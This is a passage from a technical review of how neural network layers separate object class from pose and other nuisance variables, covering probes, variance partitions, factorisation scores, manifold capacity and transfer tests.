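A decline near the end of a network may also come from the readout. Kargin and colleagues tested this on the last block of frozen vision transformers. The readout classified the direction from one object to another as seen from the camera (left, right, front or back), so chance accuracy is about 25%. The task involves the relative location of the two objects, not the pose of either.

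They compared three ways of combining the tokens before a linear classifier:

- a plain average over all patches
- a single weighted average, with weights that the readout learns from the tokens' contents
- four weighted averages, each with its own learned weights.

The accuracies below are means over the five environments.

| Model | Training | Plain average | One weighted average | Four weighted averages |
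|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Class labels | 52% | 59% | 78% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 41% | 59% | 63% |
| DINO | Matching different views of one image | 60% | 87% | 89% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 60% | 85% | 93% |
| DINO-v2, large | Extended form of DINO's training | 70% | 87% | 95% |
| VGGT | DINO-v2, trained further on 3D geometry | 56% | 88% | 96% |

Of the six models, only DeiT was trained to classify. Probing its last block with a plain average recovers little information about the arrangement of objects, but a readout with four weighted averages recovers much more. The choice of readout can also reverse a comparison. Training DINO-v2 further on 3D geometry appears to reduce spatial information by 14 points with a plain average, but to increase it by 1 point with four weighted averages.

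Some of this improvement might come from the readout's greater capacity. The version with four weighted averages has 77,380 parameters, compared with 4,612 for the plain average. The version with a single weighted average has only 769 more parameters than the plain one, but it accounts for 25 of the 33 points that MAE gains. For DeiT, it accounts for only 7 of 25 points. The evidence that plain averaging hides the information is therefore strong for MAE and DINO but weaker for DeiT, the classifier, where more of the improvement may come from the larger readout.

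A plain average may also lose more information in cluttered scenes. With a plain average, DeiT was 11 points less accurate in the city scenes than in the other four environments combined, but with four weighted averages the gap was 1 point. A plain average includes every background patch, whereas a weighted one can give more weight to the patches that contain the objects. The city scenes had different objects as well as busier backgrounds, so clutter is only one possible reason for the gap. Kargin and colleagues also fitted and tested each readout on the same objects in the same environment, so these accuracies show what a readout tailored to those objects and that environment can recover.

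Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that a token's position could be read from its contents in the early layers of two encoders trained to match images with text, one of them a version of CLIP, but that this information had largely disappeared by the last layers. At each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the token's row and column in the image, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs for fitting and 10,000 for testing. The result is consistent with CLIP's poor scores in the table. A weighted average discards the order of the tokens, so location can be recovered from it only if the tokens' contents provide it.

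However, an object's location is different from a token's own position. A language model attached to one of these encoders can still find a car from the places in the sequence that hold car features. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied tokens from inside an object into the surrounding positions, the language models drew correspondingly larger boxes around it.

Token position also became readable again inside the language models, with a peak at layer 12 or 13 in the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and at layer 7 in InternVL-3.5. The language model receives the tokens in order and adds its own position codes, so this recovery does not contradict the data-processing inequality. The decline in the encoders therefore doesn't show that location was lost. It is also weak evidence about the effects of label training, since neither encoder is a classifier.

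### Labels compared with other training objectives

Training on labels might be what removes nuisance information near the end. Xie and colleagues investigated the role of the objective by training networks of the same architecture on the same images to predict different things: distance, location, rotation, category, the identity of the particular 3D model, or combinations of these. They then compared the networks' layers using 2,000 held-out images and a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form, it is

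CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same images, with each unit's average subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

In the early and middle layers, networks trained for different objectives were often as similar as networks trained for the same objective from different random starting weights. The networks with different objectives diverged in the last stage, and those trained on rotation diverged the most. This suggests that the objective mainly affects the layers near the end, where the two depth curves also differ.

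However, two layers can be highly similar even when pose is easier to read from one than from the other. A linear probe can read pose perfectly from the toy code (c, 0.3p) but not at all from the code c, which has no pose information. Their CKA is still 0.996, because the score gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and class causes far more variation than pose in (c, 0.3p). The results of Xie and colleagues therefore show that the layers share their main patterns of activity, but showing that they also share pose information would require a pose readout at every layer.

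Their comparison with brain recordings has a similar limitation. They measured how well a linear readout of each network predicted the responses of neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT. ResNet-50 networks trained only on distance scored 0.399 on average, nearly as high as the 0.412 for networks trained on categories, while untrained networks scored 0.238. A network can therefore resemble these brain areas by this measure without learning categories, although Xie and colleagues caution that the measure may miss subtle differences.

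The accuracies from Kargin and colleagues allow a more direct comparison at the last block. DeiT, DINO and MAE have the same basic architecture and size and learned from the same ImageNet photographs, but only DeiT used the labels. With four weighted averages, DeiT reached 78%, compared with 89% for DINO and 93% for MAE. Spatial relations are therefore harder to read from the classifier's last block than from that of either other model. DeiT's training procedure differed in more than the objective, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. A comparison at one depth also cannot show whether the information was easier to read in DeiT's earlier layers.

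### Architecture

The architecture is the hardest cause to assess, because the studies behind the two curves changed it along with nearly everything else. Patel and colleagues used a maxout network, and their theory predicts that its maxima remove nuisance information. Many newer networks rely on skip connections instead, so that each block adds something to its input:

hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + F(hₙ)

If F outputs zero, the block passes on everything in hₙ unchanged, including pose. The block can also remove pose, but only by learning an F that cancels it.

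Karami and colleagues suggest that adding a correction at each step tends to remove low-level features from a network. They studied 17 networks trained on ImageNet, chosen for their similarity to the primate visual system, and showed them pictures of faces, bodies and objects, along with two gratings that had also been shown to monkeys. In the penultimate layers, the responses of units that responded to all three categories differed more between the two gratings (0.18 on average) than those of units that responded to only one (0.14). In most of the networks, the less selective units were also more sensitive to small changes in earlier layers, but in CORnet-S, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Inception-v4 they were less sensitive. They attribute this reversal to the way these four networks add corrections, which they think pushes out features that earlier layers have already represented.

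That explanation is a conjecture about depth, because they measured the response to gratings only in the penultimate layer. A difference between the responses to two pictures is also weak evidence that the network encodes orientation, since it shows only that the network distinguishes the pictures in some way. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without skip connections on the same rendered images, then fit a pose readout to every block, before and after averaging over positions.

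## Measuring whether class and nuisance occupy separate directions

Linear probes can read both class and pose from a layer that doesn't separate them. Both probes work on the one-hot toy code, even though turning a car and turning a plane change different units. They also work on a second code, in which one unit outputs c + p and another outputs p. The class probe subtracts the second unit from the first, the pose probe reads the second, and both are always right. But this code is skewed. Changing the class moves the point by (2, 0) and changing the pose moves it by (2, 2), and these directions are 45° apart instead of perpendicular.

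Skew matters once the activations contain noise. The probe has to cancel the pose to read the class, and the subtraction adds the second unit's noise to the first's. Lindsey and Issa simulated ten binary properties and tilted two of their directions towards each other. With noise and only a few training examples, linear classifiers for those two properties did worse as the tilt increased.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, tested how decoding differs from separation in trained networks. They studied two properties unrelated to the class labels, the number of dots in an image and the fraction of them that are white. In twelve networks, they deformed the activations so that the angle between the directions for the two properties grew or shrank by up to 15°. Newly fitted linear probes were about equally accurate at every angle, but removing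 one property's directions harmed the probe for the other more when the angle was smaller.

### Splitting a layer's variance

The equation h = m + a + b + d leads directly to a measure. If every combination of class and pose is equally common, the variances of the parts add up:

V(h) = V(a) + V(b) + V(d)

Here V is the average squared distance from the mean, summed over all units. The shift a comes from the average for each class, the shift b comes from the average for each pose, and the remainder d is the interaction between class and pose.

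In the one-hot code, the overall average is 1/4 on every unit, and each image lies at a squared distance of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 3/4 from it. The average for car images is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so the class shift is (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4), which has a squared length of 1/4. The pose shift has the same length. That leaves 1/4 for the interaction, so class, pose and interaction each account for one third of the variance. The table gives the shares for all the toy codes, including (c, q), where q is the product of c and p.

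| Code | Class | Pose | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| c alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (c, p) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (c+p, c−p) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Skewed, (c+p, p) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| (c, q) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One-hot | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The interaction's share of the variance grows quickly with the number of combinations. A code with one unit for each combination of ten classes and 36 orientations would have nearly 88% of its variance in the interaction, even though linear probes could still decode class and orientation perfectly. However, the partition does not detect the skewed code, because class and pose vary independently across the images and their variances therefore add up whatever the angle between their directions.

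With real images, the remainder also contains everything else that varies, such as the background, the lighting and the particular car. The experimenter should therefore average over many images of each combination before calculating d, and report the variation within combinations separately. Sorting the worked design's 10,000 images into ten classes and eight sectors of orientation gives about 125 images per combination. Some interaction will appear by chance. Shuffling the pose labels among the images of each object removes any real effect of pose, so the pose and interaction variance that remains is the chance level.

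*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) applies the same averaging to a larger system, a vision-language model. It averages an object's activations over many random scenes, which cancels the effect of the object's position and leaves its identity. Removing the identity directions then isolates the spatial part of the activations.

### Variance shares in trained classifiers

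Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, calculated these shares for three networks: AlexNet, a network of the same design trained to recognise scenes (Places), and CNN-S, from Oxford's VGG group. They rendered 3D models of beds, cars, chairs, sofas and toilets (191 to 1,261 models per category). In each experiment, they varied the 3D model and one aspect of the view: rotation (36 angles), position (36 places) or size (40 scales). Because they analysed each category separately, their results show how far the networks separate viewpoint from the identity of a particular chair, which Aubry and Russell call style, and not from the class "chair".

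The first three columns of numbers are shares of variance, averaged over the five categories and three aspects of the view. The last column is the fraction of all view-dependent variance that is the same for every model, calculated by dividing the average viewpoint share by the sum of the average viewpoint and interaction shares.

| Network and layer | Viewpoint | Individual model | Interaction | Common part of view-dependent variance |
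|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, POOL5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% | 37% |
| AlexNet, FC7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% | 31% |
| Places, POOL5 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 46.8% | 36% |
| Places, FC7 | 17.8% | 49.4% | 32.9% | 35% |
| CNN-S, POOL5 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% | 29% |
| CNN-S, FC7 | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% | 28% |

Aubry and Russell concluded from the falling interaction that style and viewpoint become easier to separate in the higher layers, but the last column makes that doubtful. The interaction shrank relative to the whole, but so did the viewpoint share. The effect of a change of view was no more uniform across models in FC7 than in POOL5, and in AlexNet it was less uniform. The clear increase was in the share of the individual model.

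A falling viewpoint share does not prove that viewpoint information is disappearing either, because a probe can still read a property that accounts for little of the variance, such as pose in the code (c, 0.3p). Aubry and Russell found other evidence of a decline when they matched 1,000 photographs of chairs with rendered views. The best match was within 20° of the correct orientation for 60% of the photographs using POOL5 activations, 39% using FC6 and 26% using FC7. They also repeated the variance analysis on ETH-80, a set of photographs of 80 objects from 41 viewpoints. In AlexNet, the rotation share fell from 35.4% to 29.5% and the interaction share from 43.0% to 40.0%, which are the same trends but smaller. They measured only trained networks, so it is unknown how much training contributed to these trends.

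They also observed that left-facing and right-facing cars lay close together in POOL5, while left-facing and right-facing chairs lay far apart. The same half turn therefore affects the two categories differently, which is an interaction between class and pose. Their table cannot include this interaction because they analysed each category separately.

### Invariance and factorisation scores

Lindsey and Issa's two scores separate the size of a nuisance variable's effect from its direction. For pose, the calculation has five steps:

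1. Choose 100 base scenes and make ten versions of each that differ only in pose.
2. Calculate the variance among the ten versions of each scene, summed over units, and average it over the scenes. This is V(pose).
3. Average the ten representations of each scene. Pose has now largely cancelled out, and the 100 averages differ mainly because of everything else.
4. Apply principal component analysis to the averages and keep enough directions to explain 90% of their variance. These directions form the "other" subspace.
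5. Project the original representations onto that subspace and repeat step 2. This is V(pose | other).

The scores are

invariance = 1 − V(pose) / V(all)

factorisation = 1 − V(pose | other) / V(pose)

where V(all) is the variance over all the images. In the toy world, the "other" subspace is simply the class direction. The pair (c, p) and its rotated version have a pose factorisation of 1. The skewed code has 1/2, because half of its pose variance lies along the class direction, so this score detects the fault that the variance partition misses. But the one-hot code and (c, q) also score 1, although one has a large interaction and a linear probe cannot read pose from the other at all. The two measures therefore need each other, and neither replaces the probes.

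A second version of the factorisation score avoids the arbitrary 90% threshold. It compares the covariance matrices S that pose and the other variables produce:

factorisation = 1 − tr(S_pose S_other) / √(tr(S_pose²) tr(S_other²))

The symbol tr stands for the trace. The skewed code scores 1/2 on this version too.

High factorisation can occur by chance in a large layer. Ten class averages span at most nine dimensions. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, a pose effect in a random direction would have only 0.9% of its variance within those nine, giving a factorisation of 0.991, so a score of 0.95 could be worse than chance. Real activations concentrate in far fewer than 1,000 directions, which lowers the chance level by an amount that depends on the layer. The experimenter therefore has to measure the chance level by shuffling labels and by scoring an untrained network.

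Lindsey and Issa applied the scores to recordings from macaques and found that both factorisation and invariance increased from V4 to IT. In a population of 128 recording sites, they then rotated the average response to each object so that differences between objects lined up with the variation within objects. This reduced factorisation but left invariance unchanged. A linear classifier became much worse at telling 64 objects apart, which shows that the direction of the nuisance variation mattered to recognition in this population.

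The study measured the effects of pose, camera viewpoint, background and lighting in image classifiers, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, and in networks trained without class labels. It counted rotation, position and size together as pose, and imitated viewpoint changes by cropping the picture and lighting changes by adjusting its colours. In the final layers, trained networks consistently had higher factorisation than an untrained ResNet-50 for all four variables. Training usually raised invariance to background and lighting but lowered invariance to pose and viewpoint. On this evidence, training moves pose away from the directions of the other variables and usually makes it a larger part of the representation rather than removing it.

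Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about class from that result. The base scenes differed in background as well as object, so the "other" subspace mixed class with other nuisance variables. The study also used a single untrained ResNet-50 as the baseline for networks with several different architectures. A cleaner test would average over all nuisance variables for each class and compare each network with an untrained copy of itself.

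Lindsey and Issa mainly wanted to find out which of these properties accompany a resemblance to the brain. They used twelve datasets, six from macaques and six from humans, covering V4, higher visual areas and object recognition performance. Networks with higher factorisation of any of the four variables tended to predict the data better. Invariance to background and lighting also went with better predictions, but invariance to pose and viewpoint had either no correlation with them or a negative one. The pattern held among networks with the ResNet-50 architecture, and factorisation combined with classification accuracy predicted brain resemblance better than accuracy alone. Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that these are correlations, and nobody had trained networks specifically for factorisation to test whether this would increase their resemblance to the brain.

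### Angles between subspaces

When class and pose each have a single direction, researchers can measure the angle between the two. When they have more directions, researchers use principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in the class subspace and any direction in the pose subspace. The second is the smallest angle between directions that are perpendicular to the ones already chosen in their own subspaces, and so on. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

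Cho and colleagues found each subspace by averaging the activations over one property, applying principal component analysis to the averages for the other, and keeping one or two components. The smallest angle between the subspaces was larger in the trained network than in the untrained one for all twelve architectures. Training AlexNet on shuffled class labels reduced the angle below its untrained value. Training on real labels can thus separate number from proportion, which the labels don't describe, but these properties may behave differently from pose and class.

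*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of a language model, instead averages the cosines of the principal angles and compares the result with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same size. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a smallest angle of 0°, which suggests complete overlap, but an average cosine of 0.5, which suggests half.

The number of components kept affects the measured overlap even more. In a 1,000-dimensional layer, any two 600-dimensional subspaces share at least 200 dimensions, whatever the network has learned. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) kept enough components to explain 99% of the variance for faces, bodies and objects. It found that even the largest angles between the subspaces were below 0.001, and interprets this as a sign of shared features. Keeping so many components could produce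 a similar result even without shared features, so a random baseline is essential. Pose and location need few components. In Aubry and Russell's experiments with AlexNet, about eight dimensions explained 95% of the variance due to viewpoint at POOL5 and six did at FC7, compared with roughly 100 for the variance due to differences between individual 3D models.

Some researchers take the subspaces from the weights of probes, as *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) did for a target and the distractors beside it. However, the directions a probe uses to predict a property may differ from the directions in which the representation moves when that property changes. In the three-unit code (c+p, c, p), for example, changes in class and pose move the representation in directions 60° apart, but a class probe that uses only the second unit and a pose probe that uses only the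 third have weights 90° apart. Subspaces built from averages are therefore safer for testing factorisation.

They still miss the interaction, however, and give the one-hot code a perfect 90°.

### Object-manifold capacity

The measures so far compare class with one nuisance variable at a time. Object-manifold capacity instead describes how much all the variation within classes interferes with separating them. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) developed the theory in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, and Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) extended it to image classifiers in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*.

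Suppose a layer has N units and the P classes are split at random into two groups. When P and N are large, the probability that a flat boundary can separate all images of one group from all images of the other drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as P passes a critical multiple of N. That multiple is the capacity, α. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes a simulation for finding it. The simulation projects the classes onto fewer and fewer dimensions to find the smallest number in which they are still separable, then divides P by that number.

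Capacity α is the number of classes P divided by the number of units N. Its highest possible value is 2, for classes that have collapsed to single points. If each class instead extends without limit along D random directions of its own, the boundary has to run parallel to all PD of them. That leaves N − PD dimensions for separating the classes, so P = 2(N − PD), which gives α = 1/(D + 1/2). If all classes extend along the same D directions, the boundary loses only D dimensions in total, so P = 2(N − D). With 1,000 units and ten directions of pose variation, the limit is about 95 classes in the first case and 1,980 in the second.

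| Effect of pose | Number of classes that 1,000 units can separate |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| Moves every class along the same ten directions | 1,980 |
| Moves each class along ten directions of its own | 95 |

Capacity is therefore weak evidence of whether a classifier retains pose, because it is almost the same whether the classifier discards pose or encodes it along the same directions in every class. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) notes more generally that manifolds of different shapes can have equal capacity. The original theory also assumes that the manifolds' positions and orientations are unrelated, and *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) derives a correction for when they are related.

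Cohen and colleagues found that capacity rose through AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, mostly in the last layers. For photographs of 50 ImageNet classes, the effective dimension of a class in AlexNet fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer. Its effective radius, relative to the distance between classes, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Untrained networks improved very little, so the change came from training. The researchers also shifted and sheared individual images by known amounts. For the largest distortions, capacity was almost 100 times higher in the last layer than in the pixels, which shows that changes in location interfere much less with recognition at the end of the network than at the start.

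Cohen and colleagues measured how well the directions of variation within different classes line up, though they did not test whether pose could be read out. Factorisation in the stricter sense would require these directions to line up, because every class would share one set of pose directions. The alignment fell after the first layers, which the researchers noted is consistent with training for recognition alone. But their measure covered all the variation within a class, so a small set of shared pose directions could exist without affecting it much.

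This is consistent with the finding that training makes networks more sensitive to pose. Capacity depends on the variation that affects the boundary between classes, so pose variation can grow in other directions without lowering capacity.

### Comparisons with human visual cortex

Another way to measure the interaction is to compare the differences between objects across positions and sizes. Without an interaction, the difference between a car and a plane is a(car) − a(plane) at every position and size, so the pattern of similarities among objects stays the same when they all move or grow. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, report that this pattern changed less in higher areas of the human visual cortex than in lower ones, but changed more in the higher layers of 14 image classifiers than in their lower layers.

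That is hard to reconcile with Aubry and Russell's shares, in which the interaction shrank relative to the differences between models. Aubry and Russell started at POOL5, so they could have missed a rise across the earlier layers. They also compared models within one category, whereas Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared different kinds of object. Measuring the shares at every layer of the same networks, with several categories in one analysis, would show which explanation is right.

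Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied shape, which is closer to class than pose is. They chose photographs in which shape did not predict category. One set had 54 objects in six categories and nine shapes. For each layer of four classifiers, they correlated the similarities among images with human judgements of similarity in category and shape. The correlation with category stayed low until the last few layers and peaked in the final one, at 0.24 to 0.37 for the 54-object set. The correlation with shape was still 0.28 to 0.36 in that layer. In fMRI measurements of the human brain, category likewise grew stronger and shape weaker from V1 to the front of the ventral temporal cortex.

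"Orthogonal" describes the choice of images better than the activations. Category and shape vary independently across the images, so the correlations can show that each affects which images a layer represents as similar. The correlations do not measure the angle between the category directions and the shape directions, or the size of the interaction between category and shape.

### Scores that require one unit per factor

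Researchers who build generative models, which produce images from a short list of numbers, have their own scores for disentanglement. They often want each number to control one property of the image, so their scores examine the numbers one at a time.

The mutual information gap is calculated from the two units that are most informative about a property. The second unit's information is subtracted from the first's, the difference is divided by the property's total information, and the results are averaged over properties to give the score. In (c, p), one unit has the full bit about class and the other has none, and the same is true of pose, so the score is 1. In the rotated pair (c+p, c−p), each unit has half a bit about class and half a bit about pose, so both gaps and the score are zero.

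DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) first measures how important each unit is to a predictor of each property. Disentanglement is high when each unit matters to only one property, and completeness is high when each property depends on only one unit. The rotated pair has perfect informativeness but scores zero on disentanglement and completeness, because both units matter equally to class and pose.

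| Code | Interaction share | Pose factorisation | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c, p) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (c+p, c−p) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Skewed, (c+p, p) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One-hot | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The last column ranks the codes in the wrong order for a classifier. The rotated pair keeps class and pose perfectly separate, but it scores the same as the one-hot code and lower than the skewed code. The gap is also zero when a layer encodes orientation with one unit for the sine of the angle and another for the cosine, because the two units are equally informative. This happens even if neither unit responds to anything else. A low score from a classifier's layer is therefore not evidence that class and pose share directions.

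### Why labels avoid the impossibility result

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can be guaranteed to find disentangled factors from images alone unless it makes assumptions about the model and the data (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018). Their theorem is about generative models, but it can seem to rule out measuring whether a classifier keeps class and nuisance in separate directions.

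They proved that two or more independent, continuous factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the overall distribution stays exactly the same. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, for example, then so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. One program could draw images from the first pair and another from the second, and the two collections would be statistically identical. A method given only the images cannot determine which pair to recover, and a representation with one unit for each factor of one pair mixes the factors of the other.

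The renderer removes this ambiguity because it records the value of each factor for every image. If z₁ is the object's rotation and z₂ is its height in the frame, the recorded rotations match z₁ but not the mixture. The theorem does not apply to the measures in this section, which all use such labels and evaluate a finished network rather than discover factors. It does apply when a researcher extracts the main directions of variation from a layer without labels and assumes that one of them must be pose.

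The theorem does not rule out disentangled representations. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right factors in practice. Class labels provide partial supervision, since they identify the class but don't determine how a network separates the nuisance variables from one another. The network's layers might mix rotation with vertical position and still keep both separate from class. An experimenter can detect that separation by treating pose and location as one block, however the network mixes them.

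## Testing whether a readout transfers to new classes, poses and cameras

A pose probe fitted on cars and planes together can succeed by learning one rule for cars and an unrelated rule for planes. Transfer tests detect this. The set of 10,000 rendered images is large enough for three such tests, each of which uses test objects that don't appear in the images used to fit the probe.

### Three procedures

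This procedure tests whether a layer encodes class in the same way at every pose:

1. Divide the circle of orientations into eight sectors and hold out the four that show the object mainly from the side.
2. Fit a class probe on the roughly 3,250 fitting images in the other four sectors.
3. Score it on the roughly 1,000 test images in the held-out sectors.
4. Fit another class probe on 3,250 images from all eight sectors and score it on the same test images. The difference in accuracy is the cost of unfamiliar poses.

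A car facing left is nearly the mirror image of a car facing right, so holding out the sector for only one of these views would leave very similar pictures in the fitting set.

To test whether a layer encodes pose in the same way for every class, the experimenter holds out classes instead:

1. Remove one class and fit a pose probe on the 5,850 fitting images of the other nine.
2. Choose the ridge penalty by leaving out each of those nine classes in turn, since a penalty that suits new cars may be too weak for a new class.
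3. Calculate the mean angular error on the 200 test images of the removed class.
4. Repeat this for every class, and compare the results with those of a probe fitted on 5,850 images from all ten.

A similar procedure tests whether a pose probe works outside the range of cameras it was fitted on:

1. Fit the probe on part of the camera range, such as distances of 4 to 6 units.
2. Sort the test images by how far their camera is from the nearest camera in the fitting set.
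3. Score the probe separately on near and far cameras.
4. Do the same with a probe that receives only the outline measurements. If both probes fail on the same cameras, the layer may encode little about pose beyond the outline.

A layer that has discarded pose can still pass the class test, because it encodes class the same way at every pose. Only the pose tests can show that the layer has kept pose and encodes it the same way across classes or cameras.

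### The toy codes under transfer

On the one-hot code, a pose probe fitted on cars alone has the weights (−1, +1, 0, 0), so it gives every plane a weighted sum of 0 and performs at chance. Fitting it on more classes would not help. In a one-hot code for ten classes and 36 orientations, the tenth class's 36 units are never active while a probe is fitted on the other nine, so their weights stay at zero.

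The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of transfer for all the toy codes. An image exactly on the boundary counts as half right.

| Code | Class probe, fitted facing left and scored facing right | Pose probe, fitted on cars and scored on planes |
|---|---|---|
| c alone | 100% | 50% |
| (c, p) | 100% | 100% |
| (c+p, c−p) | 100% | 100% |
| Skewed, (c+p, p) | 50% | 75% |
| (c, q), where q = cp | 50% | 0% |
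| One-hot | 50% | 50% |

In the representation (c, q), turning a car lowers q and turning a plane raises it, so a pose probe trained on cars is wrong about every plane. Accuracy well below chance is therefore a sign that class and pose interact, since a probe can't be consistently wrong unless the representation contains information about pose.

The skewed code fails for a different reason. Left-facing cars are at (−2, −1) and left-facing planes at (0, −1), so a class probe fitted to them puts its boundary at −1 on the first unit. Right-facing cars, at (0, 1), then fall on the wrong side. Adding a third pose, p = 0, solves the problem, because a probe fitted at two poses has to subtract the second unit from the first to read the class, and the same subtraction works at the third. Increasing the number of fitting conditions can therefore distinguish a skewed code from a one-hot code.

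### Cross-condition generalisation

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score for this kind of test, called cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). A condition is one combination of the variables' values, such as a car facing left. To calculate CCGP for a variable, the experimenter fits a linear classifier for it on some conditions, tests it on the others, and averages the accuracy over the possible choices of fitting conditions.

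Researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas of two monkeys performing a task with eight conditions. Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each division, they fitted a classifier on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two. One division was by context, meaning which of two sets of rules applied.

High ordinary decoding accuracy did not guarantee high CCGP. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after the monkey saw a picture, a linear classifier decoded context with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance, as it would be for a one-hot code. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the picture appeared, ordinary accuracy was similar but CCGP was about 80%.

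Bernardi and colleagues also compared trials the monkeys got right with trials they got wrong. CCGP for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower on the wrong trials in all three areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but its estimates were about three times as uncertain and the change was not significant. The contrast between the two measures is therefore weaker than the significance results suggest.

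They found the same dissociation in an artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. Linear classifiers could read nearly all 35 groupings of the digits from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%, but only the two groupings the network was trained on had a CCGP significantly above chance. By analogy, a classifier trained only on class labels might encode pose in a readable form that does not transfer. The analogy is loose because an arbitrary grouping of digits has no visible basis, whereas turning a car and turning a plane change their images in similar ways.

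CCGP needs its own chance level. Bernardi and colleagues estimated it by moving the cluster of responses for each condition to a random place, which destroys the arrangement of the clusters but leaves most groupings decodable. For pose, an experimenter can pick one random angle per class and add it to all of that class's pose labels. Pose stays just as readable within each class, but the classes no longer share a frame of reference. Holding out whole classes is also better than averaging over every choice of held-out conditions, because some choices make class and pose correlated in the fitting set.

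The study's parallelism score needs no classifier. It is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which changing one variable moves the representation under different conditions. In the one-hot code, turning a car moves the point by (−1, 1, 0, 0) and turning a plane moves it by (0, 0, −1, 1), so the cosine is 0. In the code (c, p), it is 1. The score is also 1 for class in the skewed code, even though the class probe fails there, so it can't replace the transfer test. Bernardi and colleagues give the same warning about conditions arranged in a parallelogram.

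### Class readouts across poses

The class test has a precedent in work on AlexNet by Peng, Sun and colleagues, reported in *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models* (2014) and more briefly in *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (2015). The researchers fitted linear classifiers on the activations of FC7, the last hidden layer, and tested them on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set with 20 categories. Each classifier had to find the objects of one category. The score, mean average precision, measures how well the classifiers rank true objects above false alarms, with a maximum of 100%.

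One experiment used 2,000 rendered images showing objects from the front, the side or an intermediate angle, with random turns of up to 15° around each view. The number of images stayed constant as views were added. Adding side views to front views improved the score, but adding the intermediate view as well made little further difference.

They then used photographs of 12 categories that look very different from the front and from the side, such as horses. Removing all the front views or all the side views from the fitting set lowered the score by less than 2%, even though this also removed about half the data. In this experiment, AlexNet had already learned from both views of these categories. When the researchers also removed the front views from the network's final round of training, the score fell by 5 points. For comparison, halving the number of 3D models in a set of rendered images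 lowered the score from 28.9% to 23.5%.

Peng and colleagues interpreted the small losses as invariance to pose, but a layer that encodes pose at right angles to class would produce the same result. Their test photographs also included the views that remained in the fitting set. If half of the test objects appeared in a familiar view, the loss on unfamiliar views could have been about twice the reported loss.

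### Networks that never saw some combinations

A network's own training can also leave out combinations of class and pose. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks from scratch to identify both an object's category and the camera's viewpoint. They then tested the networks on combinations absent from training, although each category and each viewpoint had appeared in other combinations.

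| Image set | Categories | Viewpoints | Combinations | Held out | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab, photographs of toys | 6 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars, rendered street scenes | 5 car models | 5 sectors of 18° | 25 | 5 | 3,400 |

The held-out combinations included every category once and every viewpoint once. The researchers varied how many of the remaining combinations they used for training while keeping the number of images fixed. Networks trained on more combinations did much better on the held-out ones and somewhat worse on new images of familiar ones. This was still true when each added combination was farther in angle from the held-out ones, so the improvement did not depend on training on closer views.

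Madan and colleagues also compared a single network that learned both tasks with two separate networks, one for each task. The single network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones, even when they had one eighth as many units in total.

The separate network for categories is an ordinary classifier trained only on class labels. Its advantage suggests that encoding viewpoint in the same layers can make a network's class code less stable across viewpoints. In a version with handwritten digits in nine positions, removing the final pooling step from ResNet-18 reduced category accuracy on unseen combinations to its baseline. Keeping the step did not make the network worse at naming the position.

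To explain these results, Madan and colleagues scored how specialised each unit in the last convolutional layer was. For a unit that mainly distinguishes categories, the score is

Γ = √(S × I)

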